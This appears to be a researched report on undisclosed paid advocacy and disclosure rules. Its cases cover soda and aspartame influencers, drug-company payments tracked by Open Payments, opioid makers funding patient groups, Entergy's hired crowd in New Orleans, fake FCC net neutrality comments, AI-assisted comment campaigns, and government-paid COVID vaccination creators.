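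Who hired Influenceable is unknown. Fang blames the soda industry, which had a motive and some history of similar conduct. He writes, for example, that the NAACP and the Hispanic Federation opposed New York's limit on drink sizes without disclosing their financial ties to Coca-Cola. The industry also had sales to lose. Ten states restricted soda purchases with SNAP in 2026, and Frisvold and Lozano Rojas (2026), in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, estimate that the average SNAP household then bought 13% less soda.

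The American Beverage Association openly opposed the restrictions, but that motive does not show that it paid for the posts. It denied authorising them and said it had vetted its consultants. The Daily Wire's *Soda Lobby Group American Beverage Denies Paying Influencers To Fight SNAP Restrictions* noted that none of the influencers who described payments or offers had directly tied the association to them. The denial does not cover individual drinks companies. If it is true, the missing labels also harmed the association, which had to defend itself publicly over a campaign that someone else had bought.

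### Messages that sell nothing

The FTC's authority seems to cover the aspartame posts but not the soda posts. Its guides count a whole industry as a "product", so a trade group that pays for reassurance about its members' main sweetener is advertising even if the posts show no drinks. Damon Wright, an advertising lawyer, argued that the crackdown could chill speech protected by the First Amendment. An FTC spokesman replied that the posts were "very clearly commercial speech". The soda posts are harder to classify because they were about a law, though one that affects sales. The FTC does not police political messages, and *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that no federal regulation requires disclosure of payments for political support on social media.

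When a charity pays for a video about a danger, the FTC's rules almost certainly do not require a label, unless the video also promotes something like a paid course or a book. The duty to disclose depends on a connection between the speaker and "the seller of the advertised product", and a charity with nothing to sell is not a seller. The penalty notice has similar wording. The FTC's jurisdiction is also "limited to commercial speech" and does not extend to vanity or other non-commercial purposes. The Commission said this in *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the notice that adopted the current guides, in reply to someone who wanted a blanket ban on buying fake followers.

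FTC staff told a video blogger in London that US law covers a sponsored product video if it is reasonably foreseeable that the video will reach and affect American consumers. They added that the UK has similar laws and policies on endorsements. The FTC's powers are limited to commercial speech, but that does not settle whether Britain's regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority, could require a label on a charity's paid warning.

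### Platform labels

YouTube's label applies whether or not the law requires one. When a creator tells YouTube that a video contains a paid promotion, a notice appears at the start. YouTube's *Watching videos with paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements* also includes "other commercial relationships that might have influenced the content" in the category. But its definition of a sponsorship fits a charity poorly, as does its definition of an endorsement as a video made for "an advertiser or marketer", so a creator who takes a charity's money could find reasons to leave the label off. The label also does not name the sponsor, so a creator who relies on it alone repeats one of Grasso's mistakes. FTC staff suggest wording that would fix this, such as "This video is paid for by" followed by the sponsor's name.

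Platform rules can also discourage disclosure. TikTok bars creators from taking money for political content, so clearly labelling such a post could get it removed. A candidate for governor of California paid Sander Jennings $22,000, and Jennings told The New York Times that he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments to get around the rule. FTC staff reject that method even for product adverts because viewers can easily miss it. On TikTok the disclosures ended up in a hidden section for comments flagged as potentially offensive.

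## The doctors and patient groups paid by drug companies

When an American drug company pays a doctor, it must report the payment to the federal government, which publishes it under the doctor's name whether or not the doctor mentions the money to patients or followers. The database, Open Payments, is probably the most complete public register of payments to experts in any field. Researchers have used it to check whether paid speakers disclose the payments.

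Industry money was common in medicine long before companies had to report it. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* cites a survey in which 94% of physicians had some relationship with the drug industry, most often free food at work or drug samples. Before the government published such payments, the investigative newsroom ProPublica combined figures that seven drug companies had made public into a database called Dollars for Docs. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, compared the database with what the same doctors had declared in their journal articles.

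### What companies must report

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which led to the register's creation in 2013, applies to companies that make any drug, device or medical supply that Medicare or the other main public insurance programmes can pay for. The law, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Transparency Reports and Reporting of Physician Ownership or Investment Interests*, requires them to report the doctor's name, address and specialty, the amount and date of the payment, and the reason for it, such as consulting, food, travel or speaking. If the payment relates to marketing a particular drug, the company must name the drug. If a doctor asks the company to send a fee to someone else, the company must still report it under the doctor's name.

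In 2026 companies can leave out a payment worth less than $13.82, unless they give the same person more than $138.13 over the year, according to *Data Collection* by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the register. So the register can include the price of a single lunch, a detail that neither journal forms nor FTC rules require.

The 2025 figures came out in June 2026. CMS's *Data Overview* gives a total of $14.67 billion in 17.07 million records, covering 1,833 companies, 667,898 physicians, 362,261 nurses and other practitioners, and 1,327 teaching hospitals. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* called this a record. But $1.25 billion of it is the market value of stakes that doctors and their families hold in companies, not money paid to them that year. Another $9.50 billion went to research.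 The remaining $3.92 billion, which CMS calls general payments, includes the speaking fees, consulting fees, meals and travel that matter most for paid speech.

Most of these payments are small. CMS's *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) shows that the drug company AbbVie made $156 million in general payments in 2024 across 1.72 million transactions, an average of about $91 each. Doctors get 45 days to check their records and dispute mistakes before CMS publishes them. The law doesn't ban any of the payments, and CMS tells readers that a listing is not meant to suggest anything improper.

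A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $10,000 per payment, or $100,000 if the failure was knowing. The law caps the total for each year's report at $150,000 for ordinary failures and $1 million for knowing ones, and CMS's *Audits and Penalties* notes that the maximum rises each year. For a company of AbbVie's size, even the higher cap is less than 1% of a year's general payments. In the year to September 2025, CMS imposed no penalties. It completed four audits, sent nine warning letters and contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, which led to corrections or updates in 2,170 records. Companies report millions of payments despite this light enforcement.

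### What the register leaves out

Companies don't have to report product samples for patients, or fees they pay a doctor solely for work on a court case. The second exception is odd, since journal editors ask authors about paid testimony. Companies can also delay publication of payments for research on new products by up to four years.

The disclosure law also misses some money that passes through another organisation. Suppose a drug company gives a medical society $50,000 for a conference, and the society uses some of it to pay a speaker. If the company knows who the speaker is, it may have to report the fee. If it doesn't, the law does not count the fee as a payment from the company to the speaker.

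The biggest limit is that the list of recipients covers only physicians, teaching hospitals and, for payments since 2021, nurses and physician assistants. It leaves out dietitians, journalists, patients with large followings and patient groups.

### Checking doctors' posts on X

In a JAMA research letter, *Industry payments to physicians endorsing drugs and devices*, Persaud, Al Hadidi and colleagues (2024) searched posts on X from 2022 for words suggesting that a doctor was endorsing a drug or device, then looked the doctors up in Open Payments. The 28 endorsers they found had received $1.4 million from sponsors that year. The maker of the endorsed product had paid 26 of them a total of $713,976, and 24 had received payments connected with the product itself, totaling $492,098.

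Nine of the 28 did not mark their posts as sponsored, according to The Hospitalist. The sample is tiny, and a keyword search will miss endorsements that don't read like adverts. Those are probably the least likely to carry a label, so the true share of unlabelled posts could be well above one in three. The register is also not proof that a company paid for a particular post, because a doctor might have received the money for a talk about the same drug.

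The study's senior researcher, the oncologist Aaron Mitchell, said he had reserved judgement about whether the endorsements were paid until he saw the payment data. He was concerned partly because many of the posts, unlike television adverts, resembled academic presentations, he told Healio's *Marketing for medical products on social media can have misleading tendencies* (2024). Most of the doctors were not leading experts. Nineteen had an h-index below 20, meaning that fewer than 20 of their papers had been cited at least 20 times, and half had published no research related to the product they endorsed.

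Disclosure was no better on the companies' own accounts. The researchers found 17 doctors' testimonials there, most of them videos, and eight did not mention that the company was paying the doctor.

University of Chicago researchers reviewed 740 popular social media posts about weight-loss and diabetes drugs, ADHD drugs and treatments for autoimmune disease, and found possible undisclosed promotion in about 80% of them. *Wave of 'pharma influencers' sidesteps drug marketing rules* (Koehn, 2025) reported that just over 15% urged viewers to do something about the treatment. The promotion is only "possible" because a patient who praises a weight-loss drug may be paid by the company or may just have lost weight, and Open Payments doesn't list payments to patients. *Prescription Drug Promotion by Social Media Influencers* (Gell, Dave and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 published articles and found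 that audiences have trouble recognising promotion when it is part of someone's personal story.

### Checking what doctors tell journals

The register has also shown how often doctors leave payments out of formal disclosures. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* summarises 37 studies of people who write clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition. Of 14,764 authors, 45% had at least one conflict of interest. Ten of the studies looked for undisclosed conflicts and found that 32% of authors had received industry payments they had not declared. Of the 92 US physicians on the panels for the 2022 edition of psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, 55 had received industry payments.

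Other samples look worse. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* cites a set of publications with 669 authors in which as many as 92% of the papers involved undisclosed payments of more than $250. Some of the omitted payments may have had nothing to do with the subject of the paper, so these figures don't measure dishonesty, but they do show that self-reporting misses a lot of money.

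### Opioid makers and patient groups

In 2018 Senator Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, published a report on opioid manufacturers' payments to patient advocacy groups. Opioids are strong, addictive painkillers, and overdoses killed 42,000 Americans in 2016. The report covered the makers of the five opioid painkillers with the highest worldwide sales in 2015, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. These companies had paid more than $10 million to advocacy groups and doctors tied to them, according to Reuters' *Opioid makers paid millions to advocacy groups*.

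Many of the groups repeated the industry's messages. They issued guidance promoting opioids for chronic pain and lobbied against laws meant to restrict the drugs. Senator McCaskill's own announcement, *Millions in Payments Among Findings of McCaskill Opioid Investigation*, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, added that some of the guidance played down the risk of addiction. Patients who read it would have thought it came from people who shared their illness and had nothing to sell them.

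The Center for Public Integrity reported that some of the companies said they had not set conditions on the money or made the groups advocate for their painkillers. This may be true. A group that represents people in constant pain has its own reasons to want painkillers to be easy to get, and a company could fund groups that already agreed with it, as the tobacco lawyers did with scientists. The money would still have changed the debate, because funded groups can print more guidance and send more people to hearings than groups without a sponsor. McCaskill's report said only that the groups may have played a role in the epidemic, and it did not establish how many prescriptions resulted.

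Open Payments would have shown company payments to the individual doctors but not the grants to the groups. A few months later, Congress amended the Sunshine Act as part of a large law on the opioid crisis. It added nurses and physician assistants to the register but not patient groups, which are still not covered. The Act lets states require reports that it doesn't, so a state could make patient groups publish their drug company grants.

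### Whether payments or prescribing fell

Supporters of disclosure hoped it would embarrass companies and doctors into exchanging less money. Medical Economics (2024) reported that payments to physicians fell from $1.34 billion in 2014 to $1.28 billion in 2022, while the number of physicians who received them fell from 443,367 to 424,417. The average was about $3,000 per paid doctor in both years. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter in that time, so the average fell by about a fifth in real terms.

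More recently, however, general payments have risen, from $3.33 billion in 2024 to $3.92 billion in 2025. Since 2021 these totals have also included payments to nurses and physician assistants. Companies seem to have got used to any embarrassment the register caused.

These figures can't show whether payments dropped when the register opened, because there is no earlier federal count. *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, an August 2026 article on payments to surgeons, says mandatory disclosure has been associated with fewer and smaller payments in the United States, but that its causal effect is hard to isolate.

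The evidence on prescribing is weaker still. The same article cites research in which doctors who accepted a single sponsored meal prescribed more of the promoted brand. This association doesn't show that the meals changed prescribing, because companies may prefer to buy lunch for doctors who already like their drug. Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues (2018), in *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, linked the register to Medicare prescription records to study expensive brand-name drugs. Their study didn't follow doctors over time, so it couldn't show whether prescribing changed once the public could see the payments. The American Medical Association stresses that a payment doesn't necessarily mean undue influence.

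### A register compared with a label

A patient has to know that Open Payments exists, look up the doctor and then work out whether $400 in meals is a lot. CMS counted 6,325 calls and emails involving its help desk in the 2025 financial year but did not report how many patients used the search tool. It had earlier run a focus group with patients, which suggested that visitors would need more context to understand the data. (The site does compare each doctor with others in the same specialty.)

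The register is also slow. A company that paid a doctor in January 2025 did not have to submit the record until March 2026, and the public saw it that June. Until then, anyone who wondered about the doctor's posts could check only the label, if there was one. CMS eventually removes older years from the search tool but keeps the files for download, according to its *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026).

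Defenders of the register reply that its main users were always going to be researchers and journalists, not patients. This seems right. Sayed, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*, used the register to work out which products attracted the most money. Between 2013 and 2022, doctors received $176.3 million connected with the blood thinner Xarelto and $307.5 million connected with the da Vinci surgical robot. The Association of Health Care Journalists passed these results on to reporters. One doctor's record is of little use to a patient, but researchers can use a million records to find out whether guideline authors are hiding payments, and patients benefit from that without visiting the site.

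Prosecutors are sometimes listed as users of the register too, but there is less reason to include them. Although the Sunshine Act does not limit the use of payment information in court, prosecutors, unlike the public and the press, can demand a company's books whether or not a register exists.

Medicine arguably needs both labels and a register. A label reaches people while they are deciding what to believe, and the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons similarly recommends that surgeons tell patients about industry ties before recommending a service. But a label depends on the speaker's honesty. The payer reports to a register, so a doctor can't hide a fee by not mentioning it, and anyone can search by company to see whether several apparently independent experts share a funder. Without Open Payments, the nine doctors on X who didn't label their posts would have appeared to be unpaid.

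A register of payments is easier to build in medicine than elsewhere. Doctors have licences and national identification numbers, so a company's report can be matched to the right person, and the law can define which companies must report by whether public insurance covers their products. Creators have no such licences or numbers, and the law can't define the groups that pay them in this way.

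## Hired crowds and fake comments in energy and internet policy

Companies pay doctors and dietitians because audiences trust their judgement. They have also paid to change how many ordinary people appear to take each side in public hearings and written comments, because officials may notice those numbers. Doing this secretly is called astroturfing. Investigators with the power to demand documents examined two American cases from 2017: a power company's campaign for a gas plant in New Orleans and the broadband industry's campaign against federal internet rules.

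### The orange T-shirts in New Orleans

Entergy New Orleans, the city's electricity company, applied in June 2016 to build a $210 million gas-fired power station. The plant needed approval from the city council, which ordered at least five public meetings. Several groups opposed the plant, and Entergy's executives worried that too few supporters were turning out.

At the hearing on 16 October 2017, many of the plant's supporters wore matching orange T-shirts. Dozens of them had received $60 to attend or $200 to deliver a prewritten speech, and some were professional actors, according to *Documents show Entergy, PR firm knew more about astroturfing campaign* (2018) by The Lens, the local news site that broke the story. One man said he had signed a non-disclosure agreement and collected his money at a Dave & Buster's across from the council chamber. The crowd's instructions included "Tell nobody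 you're being paid," according to *At Power Plant Approval Meeting, Paid Actors Spoke* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that helped residents.

The council hired a law firm and a retired judge to find out who was behind the payments. *Independent External Investigation* (Coman and Johnson, 2018) traced the payments through a chain of contractors. Entergy hired the Hawthorn Group, a public relations firm in Virginia, which hired the company Crowds on Demand. Hawthorn's prices were $4,000 to $8,500 for 50 to 100 supporters, $6,500 for ten speakers, and $9,000 to $26,000 for 1,000 to 1,500 petition signatures, plus a $7,500 management fee. At those prices, Entergy paid $650 for each speaker, who received $200.

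Two weeks before the hearing, Entergy New Orleans president Charles Rice texted his communications manager about hiring a bigger crowd: "Hell I would pay for more if they can get them." They settled on 75 attendees and ten speakers for about $29,000.

The manager told Hawthorn that the plant would address "cascading outages", and several speakers used that phrase at the hearing. They read from phones or sheets of paper, and some struggled to pronounce the words. Most wrote "self" or "myself" on a form that asked whom they represented. Hawthorn had told Crowds on Demand that the client "CANNOT be disclosed". When Entergy's manager asked what the recruits would say about their affiliation, Hawthorn replied that it would tell them to avoid the media and would drill the speakers to "handle and divert" questions.

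In 2009 Bonner and Associates, a subcontractor on an earlier Hawthorn campaign for a coal industry group, sent members of Congress forged letters opposing a climate bill. Utility Dive recalled the episode when the New Orleans story broke.

### What Entergy knew and what it paid

Danil Faust, an opponent of the plant, recognised a friend in an orange T-shirt who had never been interested in politics, and the friend told him about the money. Faust had signed up to speak, but the two-hour hearing ended before his turn, so he posted the claim online. Entergy staff saw such posts within a week and forwarded them to Hawthorn, but did not cancel the contract. In January 2018 Rice asked for 30 more people for a meeting on 21 February, where Faust did speak. KSL's *Power plants* reported that the council approved the plant in March by six votes to one. The Lens published its investigation in May.

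Entergy said that it had ordered only "legitimate supporters" and that Hawthorn had brought in Crowds on Demand without its knowledge. The Loyola Maroon's *Investigation sheds light on possible Entergy dishonesty* quotes Roderick West, an executive at the parent company, who objected that the investigators had left out letters in which Hawthorn assured Entergy it had paid nobody to attend.

Coman and Johnson concluded that Entergy "knew or should have known" about the payments to speakers. The evidence is much stronger for "should have known". Rice's offer to pay for more people could have meant paying Hawthorn's invoice rather than the speakers, and his manager testified that nobody had discussed paying the speakers. But Entergy bought citizens' testimony at a fixed price per ten speakers. Its first emails with Hawthorn discussed using "cut outs", a term for go-betweens who hide the real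 client. In April 2018, after the meetings, it had a line about vetting testimony deleted from the contract. It also refused to hand over some documents the council had ordered it to produce.

ThinkProgress reported that the council fined Entergy $5 million. That was about 170 times what the October crowd cost, but 2.4% of the cost of the plant. An Earthjustice lawyer, quoted by the Sierra Club (2018), called it "a slap on the wrist" because Entergy could still build. The plant started running in 2020. Rice lost his post in August 2018, and Entergy changed its rules to forbid contractors from paying people to attend or speak at meetings.

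The hired speakers may not have changed the vote. Of the 65 speakers whom Coman and Johnson list for October, 45 supported the plant and 20 opposed it. The investigators marked nine of the 45 as fitting the pattern of the hired speakers. Without those nine, supporters would still have led by 36 to 20. The hired speakers more clearly harmed people like Faust by taking some of the speaking slots, which went to whoever signed up first.

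### Eighteen million fake comments

Also in 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Four years later, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

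About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign by Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast. The campaign aimed to give the FCC "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. It cost $4.2 million, according to Common Dreams (2021), and three of the country's largest broadband companies provided most of the money. The Attorney General's report did not directly name them. The campaign also produced half a million fake letters to Congress. Even if the whole budget had gone on the comments, each would have cost less than 50 cents.

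The industry group hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. The firms were supposed to use gift cards and prize draws to attract people to websites where they could join the campaign. Nearly all of them skipped the last step and made up people's responses. Many Americans had comments filed in their names that they had never seen. Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, complained to the FCC that someone had used their identities to express views they did not hold.

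One college student submitted another 7.7 million fake comments on the opposite side, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021). Nobody had hired the student, so no funding disclosure rule would have exposed those comments.

The broadband companies faced no penalty. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that they had "direct knowledge of fraud", so it concluded that they hadn't broken New York law (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *N.Y. Attorney General*, 2021). Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in total. The largest, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million comments. Three more firms paid $615,000 in a second round of settlements (Insurance Journal, 2023). According to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*, three of the lead generators had also worked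 on more than 100 other campaigns, producing about a million fake comments for other proceedings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

In both cases, the funder denied knowing what its contractors were doing. Entergy still paid a penalty because the council regulated it and could punish it directly. New York's Attorney General had to prove fraud, so only the firms that had made up the comments paid penalties.

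The fake comments should have made no legal difference. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer public comments for the government, point out that the law on federal rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They add that a high count can still attract attention and serve as a rough measure of support, which is presumably what the broadband companies wanted.

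### Organising supporters and inventing them

Spending money to mobilise people is a normal part of politics. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* asks readers to send officials a letter, unions fill public meetings with their members, and Build American AI has used advertising to build a list of supporters. These campaigns reach people who already agree or whom they persuade, and those people can see who is asking. Crowds on Demand instead recruited people for a fee and had them say they represented themselves, while the lead generators didn't involve real people.

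Entergy's "community partners", the charities and other organisations it funded, are a harder case. Before the October hearing, Entergy drafted a letter telling them that it had given millions of dollars to hundreds of nonprofits and now needed their help. People from United Way, the YMCA, a food bank and a youth shelter then spoke in favour of the plant. Entergy had given United Way $1 million the week before.

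The speakers were real, named the organisations they came from and may well have wanted a more reliable power supply, so I would not call this astroturfing. But unless they mentioned the gifts, council members could not tell how independent their support was. In an advert, the FTC would call such a gift a material connection that should be disclosed. Disclosure would have worked at the hearing too, since each speaker could have said that Entergy funds their organisation.

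Some letters of support are borderline cases. Entergy's team had a draft that began with the writer owning a small business that supported a family, signed only "Business Owner". In an email, the team said contractors were looking for people who could sign such letters. Rice testified that the drafts were models for people he had probably already met at more than 40 meetings. Form letters are fine if the signers read them and agree, but writing a signer's personal details before finding the signer comes close to inventing a supporter.

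### Why lobbying law missed these campaigns

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires people who are paid to contact federal officials on a client's behalf to register and name the client. It does not cover paid campaigns to get members of the public to contact those officials. It also exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding, so it did not require anyone to report the FCC campaign. The act did not apply to the New Orleans hearings because the officials were local.

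Congress has tried to close the gap. A 1994 bill that would have covered campaigns aimed at the public died in the Senate, and in January 2007 the Senate voted to remove a similar requirement from an ethics bill. Opponents said such rules would burden small citizens' groups and discourage people from speaking out. Applying the rules only above a high spending threshold would address much of the first concern, because few neighbourhood groups could spend as much as $4.2 million.

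Some US states require disclosure of campaigns that urge the public to lobby. Washington State requires sponsors of large campaigns to register and report their spending, and New York's lobbying law also covers such appeals. The European Union's Transparency Register covers indirect influence, including communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives, but it works mainly by making registration a condition of certain kinds of access to EU institutions.

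A federal rule like Washington State's could have put Broadband for America's spending on the public record. It would not have revealed that the comments were fake, since the group could have truthfully reported paying marketing firms to recruit supporters. Finding that out requires contacting the people named on the comments.

### Comments sent through an AI platform

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles region, voted on rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" and offers AI help with writing individual letters. The board rejected the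 rules by seven votes to five, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which openly opposed the rules. This connection is a reason to ask Sempra about the campaign, but it doesn't show that Sempra funded it.

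It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake, or how much of them AI wrote. The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about theirs. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 genuine replies would need only one person in 25 to respond. Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece, treats all the emails as fake, which goes beyond this evidence. It also describes a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, run through the Speak4 platform, in which ten residents denied sending emails in their names. State lawmakers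 have asked California's attorney general to investigate, CleanTechnica (2026) reported.

AI makes fake comments harder to detect because it can word each one differently. In 2026 the US Department of Labor received about 47,000 comments on a rule that would make it easier to put private equity and cryptocurrency in retirement accounts. Nearly 12,000 of the supportive comments followed five templates, with identical punctuation and line breaks, and some carried the names of dead people, according to The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There’s Just One Catch*. Nobody has shown that AI wrote them. Reporters spotted the pattern because the texts matched, which a language model could easily have avoided.

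California responded with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person has submitted information to a government agency, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. The privacy group Oakland Privacy objected that bulk emails are often legitimate, and that officials could not tell real ones from fake ones without intruding on the senders, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The law does not require the sponsor of a comment campaign to identify itself, so Klink could still decline to say who paid.

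## Creators paid to promote vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments paid creators to recommend testing and vaccination. The tobacco, drinks and power companies paid for support to protect their sales or projects, whereas the health agencies gave advice with strong scientific support, and some people who ignored it would die. Their programmes therefore raise the question of whether a good cause changes what a funder should disclose to the audience.

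### State and county programmes in the United States

Colorado began paying creators in April 2021. A Denver marketing firm hired by the state picked 126 people, including doctors, teachers, musicians and Democratic strategists, and state officials approved the list. Axios' *Colorado is paying social media influencers to tout COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) reported that they earned $400 to $1,000 a month, depending on reach. They had to publish eight posts a month, according to Denver7's *Colorado influencers paid to share vaccine message to diverse communities*, which works out to $50 to $125 a post. One creator was Carlos Cornejo, a police sergeant in a town of about 9,700 whose Spanish-language Facebook page had 650,000 followers.

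The state supplied approved messages and encouraged creators to tell their own stories. Route Fifty's *'Vaxfluencers' Getting Residents to Get the Shot* (2021) reported that officials had the final say before a post went up. The label on Colorado posts read "paid partnership with Colorado Dept. of Public Health and Environment", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *White House taps influencers to promote COVID-19 vaccinations*. The label disclosed who was paying, but not that an official had approved the words.

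The state also did not disclose the cost or the creators' names until Axios obtained them through records requests. The firm's contract was worth $8.8 million. Its initial plan set aside $286,500 for the creators, less than a quarter of the $1.25 million the firm was due to receive.

Guilford County in North Carolina paid creators between $50 and $1,000, depending on follower count, in a two-month campaign run by the marketing agency Xomad. Cassie Bustamante, who usually posts about home decor, published photos from a wine bar in a post marked as a paid partnership, and wrote that vaccines would let her have friends over again. Xomad also gave creators a chat platform where officials helped them answer hostile comments. Followers would probably have taken those replies for the creator's own, and a label on the post doesn't clearly cover them.

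Michigan spent $217,000 on 567 posts promoting vaccination, or about $380 each. Lora Kawar and Amal Hadid, fashion bloggers who also work as physician assistants, posted in their hospital scrubs. Their caption ended with "#ad" and the health department's account, @michiganhhs. FTC staff later objected to disclosures at the end of the caption in Steph Grasso's posts about aspartame.

Kari Skubik, another Michigan creator, accepted state money for posts about masks and flu shots but turned down the campaign for children's COVID vaccines. Michigan Public's *To reach vaccine hesitant moms, health officials turn to influencers* (2022) explains that her own children had not had the vaccine, that she wanted more years of research, and that she expected to lose followers. Federal health officials considered the vaccine safe and effective for children. The honest-opinion rule is meant to produce refusals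 like hers, but parents who saw the campaign would have seen only the mothers who agreed to take part.

American law probably did not require these labels, because the health departments were not selling anything. The White House also recruited more than fifty creators, some of whom held live chats with Anthony Fauci, the president's chief medical adviser. Frankfurt Kurnit could not tell whether anyone had instructed them to disclose their connection to the White House.

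### Britain's Test and Trace posts

In August 2020, before any vaccine was available, the UK government paid creators to promote NHS Test and Trace, the service that tested people for COVID-19 and traced their contacts. The creators included Shaughna Phillips, Chris Hughes and Josh Denzel, former contestants on the dating show *Love Island*, who had 4.8 million Instagram followers between them. The BBC's *Love Island stars and influencers paid to promote Test and Trace* noted that the posts by Hughes and Denzel followed a similar format. Each mentioned clubbing or a resort, then said the public had to do its part to get things back to normal, which suggests a shared brief.

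The three stars did not label their posts as adverts at first, according to *Government paid Love Island stars and influencers* (Osborne, 2020). A government spokesperson indicated that the Cabinet Office, which had paid them, had been clear about labelling, and said that all three posts had "now" been marked. Full Fact's *The government spent £63,000 on influencer marketing for Test and Trace* (2021) describes the British rule as covering anyone who is paid to post, and applies it to a free government service. If that is right, a British charity that pays for a video about a danger would need to have it labelled, but an American one probably would not.

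In August, the government would not say how much it had paid. Newspapers estimated £5,000 to £10,000 a post, based on what such stars usually charge. The following January, a freedom of information request by Full Fact showed that the government had paid 42 creators a total of £63,000, an average of £1,500 each. The *Love Island* stars may have received more. Influence's *Love Island, test & trace and that £63,000* (2021), a comment piece for the public relations trade, cites an insider who said several creators had waived or reduced their fees. It also notes that the total was under 0.1% of the roughly £100 million the government spent on pandemic messages in 2020. The story would have been much smaller if the government had published the figure in August.

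### Team Halo's volunteers

Team Halo began in 2020 as part of Verified, a United Nations initiative against pandemic misinformation. It brought together more than 100 scientists and health professionals who volunteer their time to make videos about COVID vaccines, according to the Vaccine Confidence Project's *Combatting vaccine misinformation in partnership with YouTube*. The Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group at the University of London, helped set up the scheme. Vaccines Today lists Team Halo's supporters as Luminate, the IKEA Foundation, the Global Challenges Foundation and the UN Foundation.

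The volunteers, called guides, had more freedom than Colorado's creators. In VICE's *Doctors and scientists are fighting vaccine misinformation on TikTok*, one of the scheme's directors said it trained the guides but didn't tell them what to post about. It did give them talking points from partners such as Britain's National Health Service, and encouraged them to adapt these in their own way. Verified's *Creating Compelling Content for Social Media* (2022) lists rigid scripts among the common mistakes of such campaigns.

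The guides' videos carried the hashtag #teamhalo, which would mean little to viewers who didn't know the project. The guides were unpaid, so a paid-promotion label would have been inaccurate, but they had an organiser, training and partners with a stake in the message. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Our work with Team Halo* lists a project on vaccine confidence among European health professionals "in Partnership with AstraZeneca and Team Halo". AstraZeneca made one of the vaccines. Nothing shows that it paid for or influenced any guide's video, but some viewers would have wanted to know about the connection.

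### What paid health messages achieved

The best evidence that such messages change behaviour comes from *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021), a trial of Facebook adverts in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. The clinicians, who were also co-authors of the paper, recorded the 20-second videos on their phones from a script. The adverts reached about 12 million people at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas.

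The researchers randomised twice because their data came at two scales. They first assigned 820 counties to a high or low dose of adverts, then randomly chose three-quarters of the postal areas in high-dose counties and one-quarter in low-dose counties to get them. Phone location data showed that people in high-dose counties cut their travel in the three days before each holiday by about 1 percentage point more than people in low-dose counties (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.6). The share who left home on the holiday itself did not change. In the two weeks beginning five days after each holiday, recorded infections were 3.5% lower in areas that got the adverts (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%).

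Those effects are large given that most people scrolled past the adverts. At Thanksgiving, viewers watched for three seconds in only 12% of showings, and for fifteen seconds in under 2%.

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments with vaccination adverts on Facebook and Instagram, run by 174 health organisations that had spent $39.4 million on the adverts. Each experiment showed adverts to some users, withheld them from others, and then surveyed samples of both groups. Most experiments were too small to detect a realistic effect alone. Across all of them, the adverts raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a base of 55.7%. That comes to about 11.6 million people influenced, at $3.41 each.

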